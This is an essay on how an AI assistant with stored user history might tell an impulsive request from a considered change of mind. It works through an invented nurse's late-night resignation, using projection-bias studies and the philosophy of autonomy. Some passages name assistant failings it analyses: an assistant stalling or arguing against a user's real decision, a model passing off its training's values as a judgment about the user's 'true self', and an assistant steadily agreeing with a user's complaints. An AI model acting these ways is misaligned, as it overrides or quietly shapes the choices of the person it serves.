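# Telling an impulse from a genuine change of mind in an AI assistant's user

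## What separates an impulse from a change of mind?

Several AI assistants now keep information from past conversations and use it in later ones. Over months, the stored chats, notes and past choices form a user history, from which the assistant infers what a person wants. Many people eventually ask for something that breaks with their history, such as a letter of resignation or a message ending a marriage. The person may be angry, afraid or drunk and regret the request by morning, or they may have changed their mind. These situations call for different help, but the request can be worded identically in both.

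Consider an invented case. Dana, a hospital nurse, has used one assistant for nine months. She plans her shifts with it, asks it about wound dressings, and has told it more than once that she likes her ward. At 1 a.m. one Wednesday she writes that she has had a row with her manager and wants a resignation letter, ready to send at once. Nothing in the nine months points that way. Her request fits at least five situations:

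- Dana is furious, and the wish to resign will go when the fury goes. This is an impulsive deviation.
- She has thought it through and would stand by the letter on a quiet Sunday with the relevant facts in front of her. This is a considered change of mind.
- She turned against the job in the spring, talked it over with her sister, applied elsewhere, and never mentioned any of it to the assistant. The row merely settled the date.
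- Her wishes are what they always were, and the facts are new. During the row her manager told her to alter a patient's chart.
- She does not mean it. People write resignation letters to let off steam, and "send at once" can be part of letting off steam.

An impulse and a change of mind can overlap. Dana can be furious and also have made up her mind. A change that began in the spring is as considered as one she reached last week, and it looks abrupt only because the assistant never heard about the earlier part.

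So a request that is a sudden break from Dana's history may still be one she has thought about, perhaps mostly on the bus. Someone else can drift towards quitting over a year of small, similar complaints without once working out what she would live on. An assistant with a full record of that year would see a gradual, consistent trend, even though she had given the decision hardly any thought.

Whether a choice is out of character is also a separate question from whether it is mistaken. A nurse who has never refused an order acts out of character if she walks out when her manager tells her to falsify a chart, but she may well be right. (Theories of authenticity address whether such an unusual choice can still be fully her own.) A nurse who agrees to a sixth night shift in a row because she always agrees is acting in character, and she may be making a mistake. Nine months of chats are decent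 evidence about Dana's character but much weaker evidence about whether she should leave.

### Hot states and the empathy gap

People want different things when they are angry, hungry or frightened than when they are calm, and much of the psychology of impulse starts from this fact. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) calls anger, hunger, pain, craving and similar conditions "visceral factors". By definition, they feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and change how desirable other things seem. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and makes aggressive acts more attractive. A person strongly influenced by a visceral factor is in a hot state, and a person influenced by none is in a calm state.

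The intensity of the feeling matters a good deal. According to Loewenstein, people deal sensibly with mild anger, so a slightly annoyed Dana can weigh her annoyance along with her salary and her colleagues. Intense anger crowds out nearly every other goal and narrows attention to relieving the feeling, to the present moment, and to oneself. At 1 a.m. Dana still knows that she has rent to pay and will need a reference, but this knowledge no longer has much effect on her decision. Loewenstein stresses that people in this state often knowingly act against their own interest, so a clear-headed acknowledgement of the risks ("I know I'll be broke") does not rule out an impulse.

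He also separates hot states from changes in taste. A hot state follows outside circumstances, comes and goes quickly, and leaves the person's lasting dispositions as they were. Tastes change through slow experience and reflection, and the new behaviour persists. This is close to the distinction between an impulse and a change of mind, but it depends on what the person wants later. Dana's letter is an impulsive deviation if she no longer wants it once she is calm, and at 1 a.m. neither she nor anyone else knows whether she will still want it then. Her anger does not settle the matter, because a person can reach a decision over months and announce it while angry.

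Dana could ask herself how she will feel tomorrow, but people are bad at predicting this. The hot-cold empathy gap is the failure to appreciate, while in one state, how one will feel and what one will want in the other. Loewenstein proposed several forms of it, stressing that they were tentative. People underestimate how strongly a hot state will drive their future behaviour. They also forget how strongly it drove them in the past, so their old conduct puzzles them. They make the same mistakes about other people.

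One of his examples comes from a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most of them reversed the decision, and only after labour began. Women who had given birth before reversed it too, so having been through the pain once had not taught them to allow for it. The study also gives a reason not to always side with the calm self. The women in labour were in a hot state and breaking with a plan made in calm, but they also knew something about the pain that the plan had left out.

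Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch studied the gap between people in an experiment on willingness to work. They asked one group how much more of a task they would do, some when fresh and some when tired, and had a second group, who also worked on the task, guess the answers. The guesses were accurate on the whole when guesser and worker were in the same state. Fresh guessers substantially overestimated how willing tired workers would be, and tired guessers underestimated how willing fresh workers would be. A rested friend who reads Dana's message over breakfast is poorly placed to judge it for the same reason that Dana, at 1 a.m., is poorly placed to judge how she will feel at breakfast.

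### Projection bias

Economists have put the same idea into a formula. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people understand which way their tastes will change and underestimate how far. Write u(c, s) for the utility, roughly the satisfaction, that a person gets from an outcome c in state s. A person now in state s′ who tries to predict her utility in a future state s arrives at

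predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 she predicts correctly. At a = 1 she assumes that she will feel for ever as she feels now.

As an invented example, suppose a month in Dana's job is worth +4 to her when she is calm and −6 in tonight's mood, a month without the job is worth 0 in either mood, and a is 0.5. If the months ahead are calm, each month in the job will be worth +4, but she predicts 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1. That is below zero, so she asks for the letter. She expects to feel better than she does tonight, but she greatly underestimates how much better. She would stop asking for the letter once a fell below 0.4. At a = 0.3, for example, her prediction would be +1.

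Suppose instead that the ward really has gone downhill and a calm month there is worth −2. Dana's prediction becomes −4, and she asks for the same letter at the same hour, just as angry, but this time she is right. Her anger makes the job seem worse than it is, but it doesn't change which choice is better. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people with projection bias still choose consistently, given their mistaken predictions, so a single decision rarely exposes the bias. To find it, researchers need repeated observations of one person, or observations of a large number of people whose states they can compare.

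A 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which the three economists cite as evidence, used the second approach. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, when they could expect to be full, 26 percent of people who were full when choosing picked something unhealthy, compared with 42 percent of people who were hungry. Among those who would receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, the figures were 56 and 78 percent. The workers allowed for how hungry they would be the following week, but their hunger when choosing also affected their choice, even though it was irrelevant.

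Choosing a snack in a laboratory is very different from choosing a career, and little is at stake. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tests for the bias in real purchases, using catalogue orders of cold-weather items. A winter coat lasts for years, so the temperature on the day of the order should hardly matter to its value. *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Bushong (2025), explains how returns can reveal the bias. On a cold day a coat seems worth more than it will be worth on an average day, so more people order coats they should not have ordered, and some of them send the coats back. If people predicted accurately, coats ordered on cold days would not be returned more often. If anything, they would be returned less often, because cold weather tends to last until the parcel arrives.

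Conlin and colleagues found that when the temperature on the order date was 30°F lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 percent in relative terms. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, restate this as 0.57 percentage points, which implies that around 14 in every 100 orders came back anyway. A thousand orders placed on the colder day would therefore include about six extra returns. The bias can be detected across many orders, but nobody could have picked out those six on the day they were placed. An assistant reading Dana's message has the same problem, because it sees only one case.

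The effect is small, but high stakes alone do not eliminate it, since it also appears when people buy something as expensive as a car. Busse and colleagues studied more than forty million vehicle sales in the United States. Weather 20 degrees warmer than normal for the place and season raised the share of convertibles among vehicles sold by 0.22 percentage points, from a base of 2.6 percent. People might learn more from test-driving a convertible on a warm day, but clear skies also raised sales, and the weather swayed buyers who had owned a convertible before and had less to learn. Owners were also more likely to trade a vehicle in quickly if they had bought it in abnormal weather. Busse and colleagues suggest that the bias may extend to choosing a job or getting married, though they studied only cars and houses.

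None of this gives a value of a for a nurse after a row. The simple formula uses one value for every kind of state, which its inventors call too restrictive for general use, and sunshine is a mild influence compared with rage. But an argument about acts that are hard to undo does apply to Dana. Loewenstein and colleagues show that when a person has only one chance to buy something, projection bias is as likely to stop a good purchase as to cause a bad one. With many chances, it becomes more likely to cause a bad purchase, because someone who wrongly holds back today can still buy tomorrow, while someone who wrongly buys is stuck with the thing. The same applies to a resignation if the employer will not take it back. Dana has had about 270 nights in nine months on which she could have resigned. One bad enough night is sufficient for her to leave when she ought to stay, whereas if she ought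 to leave and doesn't resign tonight, she can still do it tomorrow.

### What the assistant has to go on

To tell an impulse from a change of mind, the assistant has the user's message and whatever is in its memory. *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, July 2025) describes two memory features in ChatGPT. One is a list of "saved memories" that users can open in the settings, and the other refers to the chat history, probably through a kind of search. When Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about the user's personal life, the answer did not fully match the saved list, and users had no good way to tell which memories would last or affect the assistant's behaviour. Joshi also repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time, but it did not reliably do so even though the instruction was among the saved memories. If Dana had asked in March to be talked out of any late-night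 resignation, the request might have been saved and still made no difference in December.

Even a perfect memory would contain only what Dana typed, not the conversations with her sister, the two glasses of wine, or the job interview she went to on her day off. People also bring some subjects to an assistant and keep others for friends, so a nurse who uses an assistant for care plans and rotas may leave a cheerful record of a job she complains about everywhere else.

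The empathy gap causes a less obvious distortion. Dana probably wrote most of her nine months of chats while calm. If we put the invented numbers into the formula with the states swapped, calm Dana predicts that the job will feel like −1 on the night of a bad row, when the true value is −6. Afterwards, if Loewenstein is right about memory, she forgets part of how bad it was. Her kind words about the ward can therefore be sincere and still leave out much of what the bad nights are like. If such nights are frequent, an average month in the job is worse than her chats would lead one to expect, and resigning could be the right choice by Dana's own standards even though she makes it in a rage. The chat history is not a neutral baseline for judging her anger, because it comes mostly from her calm state.

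The assistant can make two kinds of error. It can obstruct a real change of mind by stalling, arguing, or quoting Dana's old remarks about how much she likes the ward when she made her decision weeks ago. Or it can carry out an impulse, so that the letter reaches her manager before she has slept. How much harm each error does depends on the request and on how easily someone can undo the result. As long as the assistant cannot tell the two situations apart, guarding against one error means making more of the other. Relying more on the user's history does not solve this, because a real change of mind contradicts that history just as an impulse does.

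## What makes a change of mind a person's own?

Telling whether Dana is acting on an impulse or has changed her mind requires some idea of what makes a desire a person's own. Philosophers have proposed several tests, mostly in debates about free will and personal autonomy, and these lead to different conclusions about Dana's letter.

### Standing behind a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt bases his account on the fact that people have desires about their desires. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she wishes she didn't want it, she also has a second-order desire. If she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. By forming it, she identifies with that desire and makes it more truly hers.

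Frankfurt illustrates his view with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and loses. He has sided with his wish to abstain, so he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped.

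Dana resembles the unwilling addict if she types "I hate that I get like this, just write the letter". If she is glad to be angry enough to leave at last, she is closer to the willing addict. She might also want to feel the desire to leave without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel a craving for a drug to understand his patients, but does not want to take it. A nurse who writes a resignation letter to vent may enjoy wanting to leave but be appalled if the letter is sent.

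But anger can produce both the desire and the endorsement of it. Frankfurt puts no restriction on the grounds for a second-order volition, and he accepts that people can form one capriciously. He also thinks that once someone has committed herself decisively to a desire, there is no further question about whether she really wants it. Dana may fully endorse her fury at 1 a.m. and just as fully endorse staying at breakfast. She passes the test both times, so an assistant can't use it to decide which commitment to act on.

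Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, came closer to the problem. He separates what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. But Watson also describes desires that make their object seem worthwhile while they last, and in a cool moment the person regrets having thought so. If Dana's anger works like this, she will sincerely say that leaving is the right thing to do.

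A natural repair is to require reflective endorsement, meaning approval of a choice after thinking it over calmly. This rules out approval that lasts only as long as the anger. Watson also gives a reason to be careful with it, because even calm people have desires that are not really theirs. He describes someone who sees no justification for staying married but still recoils from divorce, purely because of their upbringing. Dana's reluctance to leave her colleagues short-staffed could be like this, and she would feel it most on quiet days.

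### How the desire came about

Someone who plants desires in a person could also brainwash them into approving of those desires. This worry led John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), to look at how a desire was formed. He points out that a person's wants may fit together perfectly because a manipulator arranged them that way, and that the arrangement can last a lifetime.

In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Alfred Mele (1993) quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed instead for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

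Suppose that Dana's ward lost a third of its nurses in the spring and that she has slowly stopped believing she can keep patients safe there. Looking back, she would probably not object to how her wish to leave arose. Suppose instead that a colleague who wants her post has been telling her made-up stories about the manager. Dana would object as soon as she found out. Her resignation letter could be identical in both cases, and Frankfurt's test would treat the cases alike if she endorsed the letter in each. Christman's second condition also gives an observer reason to discount any approval Dana gives at the height of her rage, since rage inhibits self-reflection.

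Read literally, the first condition is too demanding. Nobody welcomes being humiliated by a manager, so Dana might well have resisted the process that made her want to leave, and yet be glad that she now sees the place clearly. Christman's wider theory also includes the idea of "non-alienation", the subject of Michael Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012). For Dana, this means roughly that she can still recognise the wish as hers when she knows how it arose.

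A good history isn't enough either. Mele notes that the rationality condition covers only reflection on how a desire developed, and that Christman told him he wanted it to cover the present as well. Dana may have formed her wish for good reasons in the spring and kept it out of habit after the hospital hired six more nurses.

### Resolutions and plans

Both tests so far consider a desire on its own, but people also commit themselves in advance, sometimes because they expect to feel differently later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat the contrary desires a person expects to have. A diner who gives up her dinner plans because another restaurant now appeals to her is at most fickle. Someone who unreasonably gives up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat is weak-willed. Giving up a resolution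 can also be reasonable. In Holton's example, a person resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If the thirst turns out to be far worse than she expected, she would merely be stubborn to carry on.

By this definition, nothing in Dana's history is a resolution. When she said she likes her ward, she was reporting how she felt. If she had written in March "I'm staying until Christmas, however bad the nights get", she would have resolved against exactly the rage she feels tonight. An assistant that treats every past enthusiasm as a commitment will wrongly accuse people of breaking promises.

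On Holton's account, a person is also not weak-willed if she drops a resolution because she now believes it rested on a false premise, even if that belief is unreasonable. The exception is a belief that is a rationalisation set off by the unwelcome desires. Dana can therefore break her March resolution without weakness of will if she has learnt that her manager alters charts. If her anger has persuaded her that the whole ward is corrupt, that belief would be a rationalisation, though she may explain her decision in the same words.

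Holton thinks this second possibility is common. Alida Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* quotes his later claim that temptation normally shifts people's judgment as well as their desires. Someone tempted in this way does what she thinks best at the time, though she would have judged differently when calmer. Asking her what she really thinks will not help, because she will give the shifted judgment.

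His answer is to keep the question closed. Reconsidering a resolution differs from revising it, but under strong temptation reconsidering tends to lead to revising. He compares reconsidering at such a time to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. This is awkward for an assistant that habitually offers a balanced list of pros and cons. If Dana made a resolution in March, such a list at 1 a.m. invites her to reopen it at the worst moment, but if she made none, refusing to discuss the matter is obstruction. Liberman objects that the intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the original resolution.

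People often reconsider, and in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Michael Bratman (2017) tries to explain how they can stick to a plan even then without betraying their present judgment. His example is someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party, but at the party thinks that drinking more would be better. Bratman thinks such people care about governing their own lives over time and not merely from moment to moment. His explanation relies partly on this concern and partly on how they will look back on their choice.

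This second element goes back to Bratman's paper *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, which introduced the no-regret condition. Joseph Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman wanted something between a theory that ties people too tightly to their plans and one that lets their present ranking of the options decide every time. The drinker has reason to keep her resolution because she will be sorry tomorrow if she abandons it and won't be sorry if she keeps it.

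In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, anyone who sincerely intends to drink a toxin that will make them ill for a day wins a large reward, and they receive the money before the time comes to drink. Here, by contrast, a person who follows through and drinks will regret it. When Bratman asks whether a person would regret a decision looking back, he holds fixed what they believed about the facts when they made it, so later luck does not count. If the hospital closes Dana's ward in the new year, her relief at having left does not make tonight's decision a good one.

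This applies even if Dana never made a formal resolution. Suppose she planned in October to finish a wound-care certificate on the ward in March. If she leaves tonight and in March regrets dropping the plan, her leaving was like the party case. If she would instead have regretted staying, the plan was no longer worth keeping. She can also leave the ward and continue with a larger plan, such as a career in nursing. Bratman gives the example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law and keeps working towards the degree. Someone whose larger plans survive a change has broken with her past less than her recent statements alone would suggest.

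Bratman holds that a choice can be a person's own even if it breaks with an earlier one. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French and cannot rank the two. If the young man decides to stay, reconsiders, and then goes to fight, each choice is his own when he makes it. He governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck to his first choice, but Bratman also allows that a person may decisively reject an old project.

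Some philosophers have raised doubts about regret as a guide. Edward Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and argues that commitment depends on self-trust. On this view, Dana would ask whether she now has reason to trust the judgment she made in October. The choice itself may also change her into someone who is glad she made it, a problem that L. A. Paul, Richard Pettigrew and Elizabeth Harman have examined.

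### When the outburst is right

Most of these tests rely heavily on reflection because they assume that people's considered judgments represent them better than their impulses do. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks this assumption is often false, and her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. The adults around Huck have taught him that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he believes it. After thinking it over, he decides to turn Jim in and sets off to do it. But when he meets men hunting for runaways, he protects Jim by letting them think the man on the raft is Huck's father, sick with smallpox. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

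On Arpaly's reading, Huck acted for a good moral reason without knowing it. Over their time together, he had come to see Jim as a person like himself. This moved him on the river, but he never turned it into a judgment he could weigh against what adults had taught him.

Huck resembles the unwilling addict by Frankfurt's test, because he wishes a different desire had won. The no-regret condition does not settle his case, since he reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Holton's account offers a better reply, because weakness of will requires an unreasonable revision and one can deny that Huck's was unreasonable. But that judgment depends on the observer's view of what is reasonable, not on Huck's own reflection.

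Steve Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, does not support Arpaly's lesson. He may be right about Twain, but the argument doesn't depend on the novel, because Arpaly has another case that is nearly the same as Dana's.

The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) retells a case from a paper that Arpaly published in 2000. Emily is doing a doctorate in chemistry and believes that she should finish it. She is restless and unmotivated because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme does not suit her research interests. These are good reasons to leave, but she never counts them when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse, and she might well call this irrational. She can explain why she left only years later, when she is settled in another job. Arpaly holds that Emily was more rational in quitting than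 she would have been in following her own best judgment.

Arpaly argues that people can act for reasons they could not have stated, so Emily was not merely lucky. Her example is a tennis player whose best shots come too fast for deliberation but still earn praise as brilliant. In another version of the story, Emily changes her mind without deliberating. She takes in evidence for three years, and then it dawns on her that she should go.

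If Emily had used an assistant, its records would contain several years of a sensible person saying that she ought to finish her degree. Those records would be accurate but would suggest the wrong conclusion. Being calm was not enough for her to judge well. She also needed to be aware of the relevant facts, which she had experienced only as a bad mood. Dana's outburst may likewise express what she cares about better than nine months of friendly messages about her ward.

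It may just as well reflect a bad day. Arpaly explicitly does not advise anyone to act against their best judgment, and her argument gives the person acting no way to recognise the good cases. Emily differs from someone who is just irritable in that her discontent responded to real defects in the programme, and a better-suited programme would presumably have ended it. For Dana, it would help to know whether her anger would ease if the ward had enough staff, or whether she would then be angry about something else.

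### Observers bring their own values

Huck's case raises another difficulty. Nearly every modern reader feels that the real Huck is the one who saves Jim, and also thinks that saving Jim was right. Psychologists have found that these two judgments tend to go together.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, asked people which parts of a character's behaviour came from the character's "true self", the person deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in conduct they considered morally good. In a second study, participants' own moral values influenced where they located it. In a third, the pattern held whether the conduct came from the character's beliefs or feelings. So people seem to see the real person in whichever part they approve of, rather than always in reflection or, as the romantic view has it, in feeling.

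*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral traits contributed more than memory loss to relatives' sense that the patient was no longer the same person. The study measured perceptions of identity, so it leaves open whether people have a true self.

An assistant that decides whether Dana's request is authentic could easily make the same substitution. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them towards answers that human raters prefer or that fit written principles. A model that has learned to value setting boundaries may treat a resignation as Dana finally being herself, while one trained to be cautious may call it a stress reaction. Either judgement would reflect the model's training more than it reflects Dana. These studies tested people, so this is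 an inference about models, but the risk is serious because the substitution is hard to see. Dana can argue with "I think you should stay", but "I don't think this is really you" presents similar advice as an observation about her.

The assistant can partly check its judgment by imagining the reverse request. If Dana had complained about her ward for nine months and then, at 1 a.m. after a row at home, asked for a letter withdrawing her resignation, would the assistant be as suspicious as it would be of a resignation letter? If it would question only one of the two letters, it needs a reason other than how sudden the request is.

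### Judging the process

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays on how AI systems may affect what people value, starts from the premise that values change all the time and that some changes are legitimate and others are not. Ammann tries to judge a change by how it comes about rather than by where the person ends up. For her, a change is legitimate to the extent that the process respects the person's self-determination, so that she can take part in it, question it and alter its course, and illegitimate to the extent that it bypasses or weakens this ability.

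Someone who slowly learns to love jazz by listening, comparing and sometimes giving up has changed legitimately, even if her friends prefer her old tastes. She might have acquired the same taste illegitimately if her feed had shown her only what kept her scrolling. Ammann warns that AI could both cause illegitimate changes and prevent legitimate ones. An assistant would prevent a legitimate change if it kept steering Dana back towards the person described in its records.

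This view is closer to Christman's than to Frankfurt's, and it shares a weakness with Christman's. Deciding what counts as weakening someone's self-determination still requires value judgments. A row with her manager puts Dana under pressure, but she may also learn something true from it. Still, two people who disagree about whether she should resign can agree that nobody lied to her, rushed her or cut her off from her sister's advice. An assistant therefore does better to judge how a person reached a decision than whether it reflects their true self.

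### What a chat history could contain

Each test depends on different facts about Dana, and an assistant would have only some of them.

| Test | What one would need to know | Could nine months of chats contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Frankfurt) | Whether Dana wants the wish to resign to move her, tonight and when calm | Tonight's answer, if she gives it; tomorrow's does not exist yet |
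| Personal history (Christman) | How the wish arose, and whether she would object on seeing this clearly | Parts of the story; her verdict only if she has already reflected on it |
| No regret (Bratman) | Her plans, and how she will look back on dropping them | Plans, often; later regret, no |
| Resolutions (Holton) | Whether she resolved to hold out against nights like this, and what reopened the question | A resolution, if she stated one; the trigger, only as she describes it |
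| Unstated reasons (Arpaly) | Whether her anger responds to real faults in the job | Scattered incidents, with the bad nights probably under-reported |
| Legitimate process (Ammann) | Who and what influenced her, and whether she could push back | Little about her manager or sister; a good deal about the assistant |

Even a record of every hour of Dana's life so far would not show how she will feel in March. Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether an employee who resigned in anger meant to resign, but by then they can look at what the employee did next.

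The assistant's own influence is the one thing the full conversations could document well. If Dana's complaints began as passing remarks and grew over six weeks in which the assistant agreed with each of them, the conversations would show this. A short stored note such as "user is unhappy at work" would record the change in Dana but not the assistant's part in bringing it about.

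## Can past preferences judge a choice that will change the person?

When Dana asks whether she will regret leaving, she normally pictures herself living a different life with her present tastes. But some choices change those tastes. Someone who leaves a marriage of thirty years, or gives up nursing to enter a convent, may come to care about quite different things. The wishes that person had beforehand, which are the only ones a user history contains, may then be the wrong standard for judging the choice.

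### Why the ordinary sum breaks down

The philosopher L. A. Paul starts from the standard account of rational choice. You list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. If Dana thinks a new life has a 70 percent chance of going well, she still needs a number for how good it would be if it did.

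In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul argues that for some outcomes nobody can supply this number in advance. She borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary first sees something red, she cannot know what red looks like or whether she will find it delightful or terrifying. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches something that can be learned only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. A transformative experience in the full sense must be both, as having a first child often is.

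This goes beyond ordinary uncertainty. A gambler doesn't know how the coin will land, but she knows what ten pounds is worth to her. Paul's chooser doesn't know what the outcomes would be worth to her. Cautious rules such as "pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad" don't help, because they also require her to rank the outcomes. She also can't just list "I love it" and "I hate it" as two possibilities, since she doesn't know how intense the loving or hating would be.

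Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary offer. You have one chance to become a modern vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength. Your friends and family have all done it and say it is fabulous, but they add that no human can understand what it is like. So you can't put a value on the life yourself. Their enthusiasm is also hard to rely on, because they now judge the life with a vampire's preferences.

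Paul then imagines a contented child-free person who learns that people who become parents come to value parenthood enormously. If she wants to maximise her future satisfaction, she should have a child, but that means overruling what she cares about now. Paul thinks rationality and being true to oneself can conflict here.

Her solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. You ask whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become, rather than whether you would enjoy it. That is reason enough to try an unfamiliar fruit at breakfast, but it is a weak reason for larger choices. Ulusoy (2018), in *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest*, objects that a taste for discovery cannot distinguish between transformative experiences. Dana would discover something by entering a convent or by moving to a new country, so curiosity alone does not tell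 her which to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also raises the worry that curiosity leaves out concern for the spouse or child who will have to live with the result.

### Which resignations and separations count

Paul's argument covers only choices that really are transformative, and most resignations are probably not. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, gives a usable test. She thought that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions and fails for the biggest ones, which she called cases of opting. They have four marks:

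- The choice is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires.
- She cannot go back, or only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things and believes that she has a real choice.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may measure her life against it.

If Dana leaves her ward for the same job across town, the first two marks are missing. Her work would be much the same, she knows what changing wards is like, and she could probably return, so her recorded dislike of long commutes and night shifts is still a good guide. Her past preferences would be a less reliable guide if she were leaving nursing after twenty years to join a convent.

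Separations vary just as much. Ending a three-month relationship rarely changes anyone's core preferences, but ending one that has lasted decades can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, especially if the person has built her identity around her partner. Past experience also matters. When Elizabeth Harman suggested that raising a much younger sibling could teach someone what parenthood is like, Paul replied that for such a person the transformation may already have happened. By the same reasoning, a second divorce may be less transformative than the first. A user history may show what the person has already lived through.

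Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with two other ways in which lives change. In converting, the person feels she has no alternative and later sees her old life as wrong. In drifting, she makes a series of small decisions without noticing that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can lock themselves into a career or a marriage this way. They can presumably leave one the same way. A husband who takes a job two hours away, stays there during the week and then stops coming home on Fridays may have left long before he asks an assistant to help with the message ending the marriage, and he may not be able to say when he left.

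Some big choices can first be tried in a smaller, reversible form. Ullmann-Margalit's examples are living together before marrying and teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. Each trial gives the person some idea of what the new life would be like and who they would become in it. Someone considering a separation could similarly spend a month at a sister's house, though not everyone has that option.

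### What other people's experience can tell

Many philosophers think Paul overstates our ignorance. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It is still rational to look. They add that a new experience often resembles familiar ones enough for us to judge how desirable it would be.

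In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015), Nathaniel Sharadin instead argues that how a life feels depends on its plain facts and on what the person is like, and that she can find out a good deal about both. A woman thinking of leaving her husband can work out her rent on one income and how many weekends she would spend without the children. She already knows how she copes with being short of money and alone.

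Someone whose present life is bad enough can rationally choose a change even if she knows only roughly what it will bring. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon makes this point about gender transition, and it also holds for leaving a violent partner. Paul allows for other kinds of reasons too, since her argument concerns people who choose by what they expect the new life to be like. If Dana resigns because her manager told her to falsify a chart, she doesn't need to know how unemployment will feel.

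Statistics about people who have already made a major life choice bear on what an assistant should do, but they are less help than they appear. In an invented example from Sarah Moss, half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. Figures on people who left their spouses have the same defect, because they mix people who escaped violence with people who were bored. Paul also objects that a woman who has always expected motherhood to make her happy, but decides against having children purely because of survey averages, is ignoring her own view of her life.

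I think the critics are right about most real decisions, because a person nearly always has some rough idea of what a new life would involve.

Their replies do less to address the other half of Paul's problem. Even a perfect forecast of how Dana would rate life in the convent would not settle whether her ratings as a nun should count for more than her ratings as a nurse.

One answer is to ask which changes a person wants. People have preferences about their future preferences, and Paul herself suggests choosing a transformation because one wants new ones. Such wishes can be firm, as in Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. An assistant could hold a similar instruction from Dana, such as "don't let me turn into someone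 who only cares about money". This is better evidence than a remark about liking the ward, because it is about the change itself. Still, the older Russian may have learnt something that the young one didn't know, and his wife can't tell from the instruction whether he has learnt or been corrupted.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman argued in a 2009 paper that a person can correctly predict she will be glad she made a choice and still have no reason to make it. So even if Dana's future self will be glad that she left, that may not be a reason for her to leave.

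In one of Harman's cases, the parents of a deaf baby could have the child's hearing restored. They can correctly predict that if they decline, they will love the child as he is and be glad that he is not different. But if they accept, they will love him just as much and be glad he can hear. Harman assumes that treatment would be better for the child, which many deaf people dispute, but her point does not depend on that assumption. People reasonably become attached to the people and projects in the life they have, and would not swap them even for something that would have been better. The parents' later gladness would show this attachment, but not whether they chose well.

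If Dana enters the convent, she will make friends there whom she later can't imagine never having met, and the same will be true of next year's colleagues if she stays. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments that found a similar effect on a smaller scale. People came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain.

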